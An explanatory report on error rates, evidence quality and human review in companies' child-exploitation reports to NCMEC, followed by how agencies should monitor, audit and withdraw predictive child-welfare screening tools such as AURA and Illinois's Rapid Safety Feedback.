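US law requires a company that learns of apparent sexual exploitation of a child to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, whereas a company that thinks a teenager may be suicidal has some choice about whom to tell. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated just over 53,000 of the reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. False reports can put innocent people under investigation, and large numbers of them make the urgent cases harder to find.

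### Known images and new ones

Companies find known abuse images by matching digital fingerprints, or hashes. NCMEC shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash. Much of the material circulates for years. Of the files that companies reported in 2025, only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos were unique.

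Some hashes change completely if a single pixel changes. They almost never produce a false match, but an offender can defeat them by cropping the picture. Perceptual hashes summarize what a picture looks like, so an altered copy gets a similar hash. The software counts two pictures as a match if their hashes differ by no more than a set amount, and the number of false matches depends heavily on that amount.

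The table shows how many false matches a list of 12.1 million hashes would produce if each hash had 64 bits and the hashes of unrelated images had an independent 50% chance of matching on each bit.

| Bits allowed to differ | False matches per billion harmless images |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 450 |
| 6 | about 55,000 |
| 8 | about 3.4 million |

These figures are only an illustration, because real hashes vary in length and real photographs resemble each other more than coin tosses do. But they show how a small change in the matching rule can make a rare error frequent.

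Matching finds only images already on the list, so it misses every picture of a child whose abuse has just begun. In February 2026, NCMEC received a report containing apparently new images of an infant boy. Its analysts used data embedded in the files to find a possible address in Louisiana. Police identified the infant and arrested a suspect within five hours of receiving the referral, according to *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026).

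The classifiers that look for new material make different mistakes. They may classify a young-looking adult as a teenager, or a parent's photo of a rash as abuse. In a chat, they have to infer what somebody meant and how old the other person is.

Human review helps more with matching errors than with classifier errors. A reviewer can usually dismiss a false match at a glance because the picture shows something unrelated, but people would often disagree about the images that a classifier gets wrong. Even when a match is correct, a reviewer can't tell from it why someone shared the image. Meta (2026), in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said it removes such images whatever the motive but may spare the account of someone who seems to have been raising awareness.

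### A duty to report but not to look

The duty to report applies only when companies have actual knowledge of an apparent violation of the laws on abuse images, child sex trafficking or online enticement. Shehan, a vice president at NCMEC, told the Senate that the law doesn't require companies to search for violations or to include useful detail in their reports. The REPORT Act added trafficking and enticement to the list in 2024. Trafficking reports from companies rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which is evidence that companies had known of many cases and not reported them.

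The duty to report gives companies a reason not to look for exploitation, since a company that never looks seldom learns of anything it would have to report. It also gives companies that do look a reason to report anything doubtful, because they can be fined for knowingly failing to report and are generally protected when they report in good faith. NCMEC and the police then have to sort the doubtful reports.

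### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data before using it to train AI models. Amazon says it checked billions of items, removed 1,098,047 that might be abuse images, and reported every one to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 1,093,671 (99.60 percent) to be false positives. Amazon retracted those reports.

That is about 250 false reports for each confirmed one. Yet the scan's specificity was above 99.9 percent. "Billions" means at least two billion, so the scan wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800. Its precision was only 0.4 percent because abuse images were so rare in the data, which is the base-rate effect described earlier.

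The false positives came from matching hashes against a database of known abuse images, not from a classifier, and a spokesperson said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon hasn't published how many of the 4,376 real images a stricter threshold would have missed, so outsiders can't tell how many more the looser one found. If, for example, a stricter threshold would have found 4,000 of them with 10,000 false positives, loosening it added 376 real images and nearly 1.1 million false positives, or about 2,900 false positives per additional real image.

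Even that trade could be sensible for cleaning training data. Wrongly removing a harmless picture loses Amazon one item out of billions, while leaving in an abusive one means training a model on a child's abuse. The same threshold would be intolerable in a service that stores family photographs, where a person can lose their account over a wrong match. Amazon Photos, by contrast, has people verify matches before acting on them. It reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

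Amazon's mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting an item as for removing it. A report takes up other people's time, and these reports gave them nothing to work with. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays NCMEC's complaint that they contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC therefore couldn't have discovered the false positives by checking, and it learned of them only in January 2026. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on, but that is quite different from warning that nearly all of them would be wrong.

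The reports also misled the public. Companies can tick a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form, and in the first half of 2025 NCMEC counted 485,000 reports in this category, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers and at least one Senate press release presented the total as a measure of abuse images made with AI, but none of Amazon's reports concerned such an image. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, blames both Amazon and NCMEC, because NCMEC had known for months that companies used the box to mean different things.

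Amazon could have found the problem with little work. A reviewer who looked at 500 random flags for ten seconds each would have finished in under an hour and a half and found about two real images. Reviewing all 1.1 million at that speed would have taken one person about a year and a half, a small expense for Amazon. By August 2026, Amazon was having people confirm each detection before reporting it, and its reports included the file and the web address where it was found, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

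### Reports that are true but useless

Police may be unable to act on a report even when it is correct. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), police judged over 80 percent of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on impossible to act on, partly because the information wasn't useful. The dating app Grindr included a location in 35 percent of its reports in 2024 and in only 4 percent in 2025. Some of those reports surely concerned real children. Counting them as false positives would make the companies' detection look worse than it is, but counting them as successes would ignore that nobody could find the child.

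For the child, a correct report without a location has much the same result as a false negative, but the report can be easier to fix. More than 90 percent of the reports from X.AI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, at first contained too little information about the user to act on. After NCMEC raised the problem with X.AI's sister company, X Corp., X.AI resubmitted all of its past reports with more information. This did not require changing the detection threshold, although a child may have waited months for the corrected report.

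### The dispute over Meta's reports

Meta sends more reports than any other company, nearly 11 million in 2025. In 2026, investigators testifying in New Mexico called many of its tips "junk." On March 16, NCMEC wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Judiciary Committee, complaining about eight companies. According to the committee's summary, NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million Meta reports about enticement and trafficking. It also complained of duplicate reports, violent content unrelated to children, and 11 cases in which Meta failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

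The Washington Times (2026), citing the letter, reported that police had closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because they lacked the information to open an investigation. Neither figure is a false positive rate, for the same reason that Snapchat's figure isn't.

Meta replied on May 19, conceding several of the problems and saying it had fixed them. It said a fault in bundling files had attached gory material to reports, and an expansion of scanning on Instagram in mid-2025 had produced a burst of near-identical reports. Meta also said NCMEC had asked it to report only the most urgent suicide cases. If so, Meta may have failed to escalate some cases because both organizations wanted a higher threshold, though that wouldn't excuse missing an urgent one.

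In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for reports of sexual messages to a child where there were no aggravating features. NCMEC was supposed to make these reports available for information, without sending them directly to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, the police units that investigate most American tips. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC had sent them to the task forces anyway, and that fixing the error cut the number of reports reaching the task forces, excluding those about abuse imagery, by about 45 percent.

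If Meta's figure is right, nearly half of those reports had reached investigators against the agreed plan, and NCMEC was responsible for some of the "junk". The fix changed who received the reports but not how many were accurate. A low-priority report may still describe an adult sending obscene messages to a child, and someone has to decide when a series of such reports deserves a detective's attention. Meta also planned further changes to its reporting, and by August NCMEC credited it with making sure that reported conduct met the legal threshold.

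### When the child's age is a prediction

One of NCMEC's complaints was about false positives from Meta's age classifier, which estimates age from profile information, account activity and interactions with other accounts. If the classifier suggests that a user who claims to be an adult is really a minor, Meta may report a sexual conversation between that user and another apparent adult as exploitation of a child.

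A classifier's flag can be weak evidence by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose Meta examines a million sexual conversations between people who say they are adults, and 2,000 of them involve a minor. If the classifier flags 80 percent of those 2,000 and 1 percent of the rest, it will produce 1,600 correct flags and 9,980 false ones. If Meta reported every flag, only about one report in seven would involve a minor.

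According to Meta's letter, police said they couldn't get judges to authorize requests for users' records because Meta's reports didn't adequately explain why the company believed a user was a minor. Police also said they had too few staff to check on a child's welfare based on the report alone.

Meta responded in March 2025 by adding an explanation of the technology and the text of users' profiles to its reports. It also began including at least 30 messages from any reported conversation, in case the supposed minor had mentioned their age. In December 2025 it added a label, "Age Assertion Discrepancy," for reports in which the classifier flags a user as a suspected minor, the user claims to be an adult, and no younger age appears in the conversation or profile.

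Labeling these reports is better than discarding them, because a 14-year-old who is hiding her age from an adult may do so for the whole conversation. NCMEC can set the labeled reports aside for a closer look and first send police the reports that include a stated age. But the label doesn't make the age prediction more accurate. Two adults can still have a private conversation sent to NCMEC because one of them uses Instagram like a teenager. On ChatGPT, an adult mistaken for a minor would have to verify their age with a selfie, but here the same error can expose adults to suspicion of a serious crime.

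### People wrongly accused

In 2022 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill wrote about a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. His phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them, and Google closed his account and reported him. Police obtained his photos, messages and search history and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, so he lost his email, years of family photographs and his phone number. A father in Houston had a similar experience.

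According to Hill, a human moderator would have reviewed the pictures before Google reported them. The moderator had only the same information as the classifier, a photograph of a child's genitals. The facts that would have cleared the father were in his messages to the doctor. In cases that look medical, a company could ask the user for an explanation before making a report, but an abuser would give one too, and might destroy evidence.

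A mistaken ban can do harm even if the police are never involved. In 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had banned for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and whose accounts it restored after journalists asked about them. These cases show that the normal appeal can fail, but not how often bans are wrong. Meta also removes linked accounts, so one mistake can spread to others. After removing nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualized comments or requests in early 2025, it removed another 500,000 accounts linked to them. It also tries to stop the same devices from opening new accounts. These measures make sense against a predator with several identities, but they can leave someone wrongly banned without a business page or any way to contact Meta about the ban.

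Clearing a person should also be a separate decision from closing the police case. An investigator may close a case for lack of evidence without believing the suspect is innocent, and a company may reasonably keep the suspect's account closed. But when police find that the reported image was a medical photograph, the company has no good reason to keep treating its flag as correct.

### How many reports prove relevant in Europe

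About 77 percent of CyberTipline reports in 2025 involved users outside the United States, so police elsewhere also depend on American companies' thresholds. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged just over half of them relevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 in 2020. They confirmed abuse material in about 20 percent and classed about 11 percent as false positives, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the figures.

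In the Irish figures, more than two-thirds of the reports were neither confirmed nor classed as false. A report can lack relevance because the image is legal in that country, because the police can't tell whether the person shown is a minor, or because too little information came with it. It is therefore a mistake to treat every report that wasn't relevant as a false accusation, as opponents of scanning sometimes do, or to count every report as an abused child, as supporters sometimes do.

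### Scanning under European law

In the European Union, privacy rules for electronic communications normally stop companies from scanning private messages. From 2021, a temporary exemption let them do so voluntarily. *Child sexual abuse online* (European Parliament, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Parliament backed a further extension to August 2027 but wanted scanning to be targeted and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Talks with the member states' governments failed. Parliament then rejected the original proposal by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, 2026), and the exemption lapsed after April 3.

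The center-right EPP Group claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that the lapse caused companies to miss as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse a day. That is hard to believe, because the CyberTipline received about 58,000 reports a day from the entire world in 2025, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on April 4 that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Some detection may well have stopped at other companies, but the claim doesn't establish how much.

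EU governments approved a new exemption on July 23 that lasts until April 3, 2028. It allows voluntary detection of abuse images and grooming but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

A permanent law is still under negotiation. Negotiators disagree over whether companies may choose to scan all their users or must scan only those under suspicion (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). The governments favor keeping voluntary scanning. A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Breyer, a campaigner against the law, welcomed the result as a defeat for mass scanning (2026, *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*).

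Whether a company scans everyone's messages or only those of suspects has a large effect on errors. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of abusive messages and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. If the company scans everyone, and one message in 100,000 is abusive, fewer than 1 percent of the filter's flags will be correct. If it scans only suspects, and one in 100 of their messages is abusive, about 90 percent of the flags will be correct. But scanning only suspects misses all the abuse on other accounts, however good the filter is, and many offenders have never come to the attention of police.

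The governments' version of the law would also create an EU Centre to process companies' reports before they reach national police, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*. The Centre could spare the police some false reports if companies send it enough evidence to judge them. NCMEC has had problems with reports from Amazon that lacked such evidence.

### Review before reporting

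A company could make its reports more reliable by having a person check them before they are sent. The main objection is delay. Police found the infant in Louisiana within hours of the referral, and if the report had waited a week for a moderator, he would have spent that week with his abuser. Review is also hard on the people paid to do it, who have to look at the abuse of children.

Delay is a weaker argument against company review when the alternative is sending every report to NCMEC, because someone still has to sort them. If the company skips review, that work falls to NCMEC, which knows less about the account. The 4,376 real images that Amazon found spent months among more than a million false reports, and NCMEC got usable web addresses for them only after Amazon's staff had done the review.

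Skipping human review can also slow the police. Two federal prosecutors said in 2024 that they weren't permitted to open most tips from the major social media companies without a warrant because software had generated them, according to Tech Oversight's *New Meta System Slows Law Enforcement Efforts to Find, Help Victimized Children* (2024), a reprint of a Guardian article. The tips often contained too little information to get a warrant, and the evidence could disappear from the company's servers in the meantime. The REPORT Act has since lengthened the time companies must keep reported material from 90 days to a year, which should help preserve evidence but not shorten the wait for a warrant.

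The burden on staff is a stronger objection to human review, and it grows as the filter improves. A person who reviewed Amazon's flags would have seen about one abuse image in every 250 pictures. A reviewer for a nearly perfect filter would see abuse in almost every picture and correct almost no mistakes. Review is therefore most useful for loose matches and uncertain classifier scores. When an image exactly matches one that NCMEC's analysts have already checked three times, another viewing adds little accuracy, though in the United States it may still mean that police don't need a warrant.

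Companies can limit the delay by reviewing in order of urgency. A new image of a young child, or a chat in which an adult is arranging to meet one, should go to a reviewer within minutes, and to NCMEC unreviewed if no reviewer is free. A loose match to a picture that is twenty years old, found on a public website, can wait a few days. Companies should mark unreviewed reports as such, so that the recipient knows how much to trust them.

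### Evidence and feedback

A useful report lets its recipient check the flag and find the people involved. It should include the file or conversation, the time, the account details and any location data the company lawfully has. It should also state what triggered the flag, since a match to a known image, a classifier's score and a guess about age are not equally reliable. Collecting more data can harm the user when the flag is wrong, as it did when police read the messages of the father in San Francisco, so a company should review the flag before it sends a full account history.

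Companies also need to learn what happened to their reports, and "not actionable" is too vague to help them. Police and NCMEC could instead give one of a few specific reasons.

| What the recipient found | What the company should change |
|---|---|
| The image shows no abuse | Tighten the match or add review |
| Everyone in the chat is an adult | Require evidence of age beyond the classifier |
| The abuse is real, but nobody can locate the child | Send account and location data |
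| The report repeats an earlier one | Combine reports before sending |
| The report arrived after further abuse | Review urgent cases sooner |

Only the first two are false positives. A company that raised its threshold in response to the other three would miss more children without making its reports more useful. Roblox faces this risk. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, Roblox promised to change its reporting threshold to reduce reports that police can't act on, although NCMEC had also criticized it for reporting too few cases in which violent online groups coerced children into harming themselves.

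In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. The committee credits its own inquiry, which opened in April, but according to NCMEC's annual report, Amazon, Grindr and X.AI were already improving early in the year. NCMEC is also not fully independent, since Amazon helps fund it and has a seat on its board, though it has still criticized Amazon in public. The committee's summary of the August letter lists new procedures and fuller reports but gives no false positive rate for any company after the changes. Police could estimate this rate by recording the outcome of a random sample of each company's reports, including those they would otherwise have closed unread.

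## Monitoring a live system and deciding when to withdraw it

Whoever runs a screening system has to notice when it isn't working and decide whether to repair or withdraw it. A 2021 ACLU survey cited by Saxena and Guha found that 26 US states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them. Some child welfare agencies, in the United States and abroad, have dropped a tool or refused to adopt one.

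The fault may lie in the prediction, if the score doesn't separate endangered children from safe ones well enough; in the threshold, if the flags don't suit the available staff and response; or in the use, if staff misread the score. A tool can also lack legitimacy, meaning the public or its representatives don't accept it, however accurate it is.

| Tool | What happened | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
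| AURA, Los Angeles County | The county tested it on 2013 referrals and never used it | Threshold and legitimacy |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | The state dropped it in 2017 | Prediction and use |
| Safety at Screening Tool, Oregon | The state used it from 2018 to 2022 | Legitimacy; the state gave no error rates |
| Newborn risk model, New Zealand | A minister stopped the trial in 2015 | Legitimacy |
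| What Works models, England | Researchers tested them in 2020 and advised caution | Prediction |
| Decision Support, Denmark | Two municipalities tried it on 208 cases | Prediction |

### AURA's 3,829 false positives

The software company SAS built AURA for Los Angeles County's child welfare department to score referrals from 1 to 1,000, using earlier referrals along with police, mental health and addiction records. SAS tested it on 2013 referrals, looking for children who died, nearly died or were severely injured within six months. At a cutoff of 900, AURA flagged about 4,000 referrals, of which 171 preceded such an event, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters*. That was 76 percent of all such events, so AURA missed about 54.

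The other 3,829 flags were false positives, so precision was 4.3 percent. Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, warned in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (2017) that so many false positives could overwhelm the department. He also objected that SAS's proprietary software was a "black box." The county abandoned the project.

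Four thousand flags a year, or about 11 a day, would be far too many if each led to a removal, but perhaps not if each led to a second look by a supervisor. The county now uses another tool in roughly that way. Its Risk Stratification Model scores every referral the hotline sends for investigation, and supervisors give closer oversight to those in the top 10 percent that involve a child aged ten or younger. With about 30,000 investigations a year, that could mean nearly 3,000 flags. So the number of flags alone didn't make AURA unworkable. The county hadn't decided what a flag would lead to, and it couldn't explain to families how the software had produced one.

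### Extreme scores in Illinois

Rapid Safety Feedback, from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its partner Mindshare Technology, scored Illinois children from 1 to 100 after an abuse allegation. The state described the score as the risk that a child would be killed or severely injured within two years. More than 4,100 children got a probability of 90 percent or more, and 369 children under nine got 100 percent, according to Chicago Tribune figures that Miller (2017) quotes in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*. If these probabilities were accurate, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would be expected to die or suffer severe injuries within two years.

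Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed only how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe harm. It called the wording on the state's screen confusing, blamed errors in the state's data, and noted that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the cases it had analyzed. It had also recommended sending the scores to trained reviewers instead of frontline caseworkers, but caseworkers received so many alerts that they felt overwhelmed.

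Illinois's Rapid Safety Feedback tool had not given 17-month-old Semaj Crosby a high-risk score before she died in April 2017, despite at least ten earlier abuse investigations. The Associated Press (2017) reported that two of the cases the tool had missed were full of data entry errors. The tool also failed to link children's records to investigations of siblings or other adults in the home. The department's director said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" and ended the program. *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*, in The Chronicle of Social Change, reported that the state had awarded the contract without competitive bids, which also damaged the program's legitimacy.

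A few missed deaths can't show that a tool ranks children badly. Suppose it flags 3 percent of all children, including three of the ten who later die. That is ten times better than chance, but newspapers can still report seven missed deaths. Illinois needed to compare the rates of death and severe injury among high-scoring and low-scoring children. The missing family links are better evidence of weak prediction, because they left out history that the score was supposed to summarize. A later study found that Rapid Safety Feedback did not reduce repeat maltreatment, according to *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023).

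### Oregon and New Zealand

Oregon modeled its Safety at Screening Tool on the AFST, but used only child welfare records and added a "fairness correction" meant to reduce racial bias. In May 2022 the state told staff that, to reduce disparities in investigations, it would stop using the tool. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported that a spokesman wouldn't describe the disparities but said the tool wouldn't work with the state's new screening process. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state dropped the tool because it had made disparities worse or only because it didn't fit the new process.

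The replacement, Structured Decision Making, is a set of assessments that staff complete by hand, and it also makes errors. Los Angeles uses the tool's risk assessment for families under investigation. According to Nash's figures, that assessment had rated 112 of 254 children who died there (44 percent) as low or moderate risk.

New Zealand officials wanted to score all 60,000 children born in one year and observe them for two years to see whether the predictions came true, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). Anne Tolley, the minister for social development, stopped the study, saying "These are children not lab rats" (quoted in Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*). The New Zealand Initiative's *Overhaul of Child, Youth and Family needs to be evidence-driven* objected that no child would have lost any services and that staff would still have had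 to respond to children at risk.

Tolley's objection still had some merit, since officials would have held a list of high-scoring babies without offering them anything extra. McLean reports in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that a statistician, Nevil Pierse, also condemned the study in a scientific review. The ministry could have avoided the ethical problem by scoring children born years earlier, whose later records already existed. Such a test can show whether a live test is worth proposing, though it can't reveal faults that appear only with live data.

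### Weak predictions in England and Denmark

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research center, worked with four English local authorities to predict outcomes such as whether a child would later need a protection plan. Before they began, the researchers decided that a successful model would need an average precision above 0.65 (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021, *Machine learning in children's services*). This measure summarizes precision across all thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of their 24 models passed. The models missed four in five children at risk on average, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*.

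An average precision of 0.65 is much harder to reach when the outcome is rare. A model that ranks children at random has an average precision about equal to the base rate, which was between 2 and 17 percent in these pilots. Flags that are right four times in ten are therefore well above chance, and might be accurate enough for offering a family voluntary help. Missing four in five children is a more serious weakness, because a social worker could drop a valid concern after seeing a low score.

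Denmark's Decision Support entered a pilot before anyone outside the project had checked it. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, obtained its formula through a freedom of information request. The formula combines nine facts, including the child's age, recent reports and past placements, into a score from 1 to 10. Its developers counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days of a report, the child was placed away from home, was the subject of a severe new report, or received a preventive measure, which can be as mild as a place in a youth club.

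Age has the largest weight in the formula. If a report alleges physical or sexual abuse of a newborn with no history, the newborn gets a 6. A 17-year-old with no history gets an 8 even if the report alleges no abuse, crime or parental addiction. A caseworker who followed the scores would visit the teenager first. One likely reason for age's large weight is that severe reports include crimes committed by the child, and babies don't commit crimes.

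Hansen and colleagues also found that the developers had standardized the data before setting some aside for testing, which lets information from the test cases leak into the model. Because the dataset had about 120,000 reports, that leak probably mattered much less than the weight on age.

Legitimacy was a problem in Denmark too. In *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder found that all four Danish attempts to build such tools were cancelled, paused or substantially changed. The municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to combine records such as parents' unemployment and missed dental appointments to find families before anyone reported them, and the plan caused a public controversy over surveillance.

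### Tools that agencies have kept

On its website in October 2026, Allegheny County still described the AFST, which Vaithianathan and colleagues built, as in use. New York City's child welfare agency has used an internal model to choose open investigations for extra review. According to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026), Los Angeles started using its model in three offices in 2021 and added the last regional office in June 2026.

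The Los Angeles report cites an evaluation in which deaths and near-deaths after high-risk investigations were 23 percent lower in pilot offices than in others. If that is right, the tool and the extra supervision together have prevented serious harm. But the tool's developers wrote the report, and the pilot offices may have differed from the others in ways the evaluation couldn't adjust for. Once every office takes part, the county will no longer have a comparison group.

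These tools don't necessarily predict better than the abandoned ones. Allegheny and Los Angeles published their methods and decided what staff would do with a score, which AURA's sponsors hadn't done. These steps make a tool easier to defend and correct, but an agency can still keep a useless tool for years if nobody checks it.

### What to log

A log should let a reviewer reconstruct any decision. It should record the data the model received, the model version, the score, the threshold, what staff saw, what they did and why. It should also link each case to later referrals, injuries and removals.

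Los Angeles has begun to do some of this for a new and riskier use of its model. Since July 2025, the software has also flagged low-risk investigations that managers might close without a visit. In five months, it flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations in three offices. Staff in all three found that some families scored low only because the county had little history on them, even though the caller's account clearly warranted an investigation.

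For three months from May 2026, the county planned to ask managers each week whether staff had reviewed each of these flags, what they decided, and why if they rejected it. It would then check whether anyone reported the child again. The reasons for rejecting flags are especially useful because a recurring reason points to information the model lacks. An earlier review examined 40 referrals of Black children that hotline screeners had sent for investigation despite low scores. The reviewers judged that the screeners had been right, and many of the referrals involved domestic violence.

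### Catching coding faults and drift

Running invented families through the live system can reveal broken software quickly. If a test family with three earlier cases should score 14 and the system returns a 6, a query has probably failed. A daily test like this could have caught the AFST's false zeros, which lasted until 2019. Another test family, with siblings under different case numbers, could have caught the missing links in Illinois.

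Drift is slower and happens when the families, the records or the staff change but the model stays the same. Michael Sanders of What Works told Community Care that text from social work reports is particularly vulnerable because practices, staff and writing styles change. A simple warning sign is a change in the share of cases flagged. If a county screens 400 referrals a week and normally flags 24 percent, it should expect about 96 flags. Chance alone would rarely take the number below 70 or above 122, so a weekly count outside that range is worth investigating.

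The Los Angeles figures contain a possible example. Scores of 1 to 5 are supposed to cover the bottom half of investigations, but in the three offices they covered 58 percent. Chance can't explain a gap that large in 2,005 investigations. Those offices may receive less serious cases, or the scale may have drifted since the developers built it. Checking the share across the whole county would help show which explanation is right.

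A tool can keep flagging the same share of cases while its flags become less accurate, so an agency also needs to compare predicted and actual outcomes. That takes two years for a tool that predicts removal from the home within two years. Repeat referrals give a faster but less reliable warning.

The threshold needs a review at least once a year, and whenever the law, the services or the number of staff changes. Software companies need more frequent checks because they update their models often. They can run the same test conversations before and after every release, as outside testers did for ChatGPT for Teens. New York's annual certification of age checks is a sensible minimum, but a company can change its software the day after the test.

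### Sampling the cases nobody flagged

None of these checks finds the real cases that the system missed. For that, someone has to examine unflagged cases at random. In the earlier example, clinicians who found no emergencies in 3,000 unflagged conversations could say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 0.1 percent. The same limit applies to accounts. If p is the share of unflagged accounts that belong to a teenager in danger, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 3,000 is:

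(1 − p)^3000

The chance falls to 5 percent when p is just under 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

A random sample of unflagged accounts can contain no teenagers in danger even when the filter has missed hundreds. At its middle setting, the invented chatbot filter found 1,150 teenagers in danger and missed 350 among 995,600 unflagged accounts. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged accounts would include none of the 350 about a third of the time. The company would then know only that the rate of missed cases was probably below 0.1 percent, or fewer than 1,000 teenagers, so the filter's sensitivity could be anywhere between 54 and 100 percent.

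To rule out more than 100 missed teenagers in a million accounts, the company would need to review a sample of 30,000 accounts and find none. If reviewers recognize only 80 percent of the real cases they read, finding none in a sample of 3,000 rules out only rates above 0.125 percent.

The company can learn more from the same amount of review work by sampling heavily just below the threshold. In the earlier example, 320 of the 350 missed teenagers were among 47,055 accounts with a probability of danger between 0.1 and 4.8 percent. A sample of 3,000 accounts from that group would contain about 20 of them, enough to estimate the group's total at roughly 310, with a 95 percent range of about 190 to 480. The company would still have to sample the lowest scores, because a filter that doesn't recognize a new slang term for suicide will give low scores to messages that contain it.

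Counties need much smaller samples because harm is more common among referrals. If 8.5 percent of unflagged referrals involve harm, as in the invented county described earlier, a county could estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 600 unflagged referrals a year.

### Telling families and hearing appeals

Nash warned that parents might be poorly equipped to dispute a finding that looked scientific. A county could help by telling them at the first visit that software had scored the referral. On request, it could also give them the score and the records behind it, without naming the caller. Parents could then point out, for example, that a jail record belongs to somebody with the same name.

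An urgent visit can't wait for an appeal, so the appeal has to help the family in some other way. Someone with authority over the case could correct the record, recalculate the score and, if the flag was the only reason for concern, close the investigation early. The county should also keep the mistaken flag from raising the family's future scores.

People who report concerns can help find the false negatives that parents won't appeal. For example, a teacher who learns that the county has closed a referral could ask for a second review. Two of the Los Angeles offices already contact the person who made the report, among others, before deciding whether to close a low-risk case. Counting appeals is useful, but a low number doesn't show that a tool is accurate, because frightened parents may not complain.

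### What outsiders may inspect

In the Danish audit, Hansen and colleagues could use the formula alone to calculate how age changed a score, but they couldn't measure the tool's accuracy because the developers declined to share their code or evaluation results. An agency should publish the model's inputs and weights, its thresholds, its error rates with their margins of uncertainty, and a dated list of changes. Independent researchers also need case records without names, in a secure system, to check the error rates.

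A company that screens for sexual exploitation has a good reason to disclose less about its filter, since offenders could use the details to avoid detection. It could let vetted testers run their own cases through the filter and publish the results without revealing the threshold.

### Stopping rules

An agency should decide before launch what would make it withdraw a screening tool, because staff who have spent years on the tool will find reasons to keep it, while a scandal will push officials to justify dropping it. The figures below are only suggestions.

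| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A test family gets the wrong score | Hide all scores until the fault is fixed, then rescore recent cases |
| The share flagged stays outside its normal range for four weeks, with no explanation | Suspend defaults and automatic actions |
| Sensitivity for one group is 10 points below the average, and chance can't explain it | Suspend low-risk recommendations and commission an outside review |
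| At the agreed cost ratio, decisions with the tool are no better than decisions without it | Withdraw the tool |
| No independent evaluation has appeared by the agreed date | Withdraw the tool |

The last rule prevents a tool from staying in use only because nobody has studied it. But a deadline is not enough if the agency can't isolate the tool's effect. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019) listed results the state expected by December 2019, but acknowledged that it might be hard to identify the effect of any one change. The state had centralized its hotline and hired many new staff while introducing the tool.

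A single missed death is a poor basis for withdrawing a system. Even with a sensitivity of 76 percent, AURA would have missed about one severe incident a week. A missed death should trigger a review of that case and a check for coding faults, but the decision to withdraw should be based on error rates.

### The errors that withdrawal restores

When a county withdraws a tool, screeners go back to deciding without it, and their errors may go uncounted. Nash examined Los Angeles referrals from 2012 to 2016 that ended in a child's death. Investigators had substantiated the allegation in 99 of these cases and had not in 167. Some of the 167 children may have died from causes unrelated to the allegation, but these figures are not evidence that investigators could reliably tell which children were safe.

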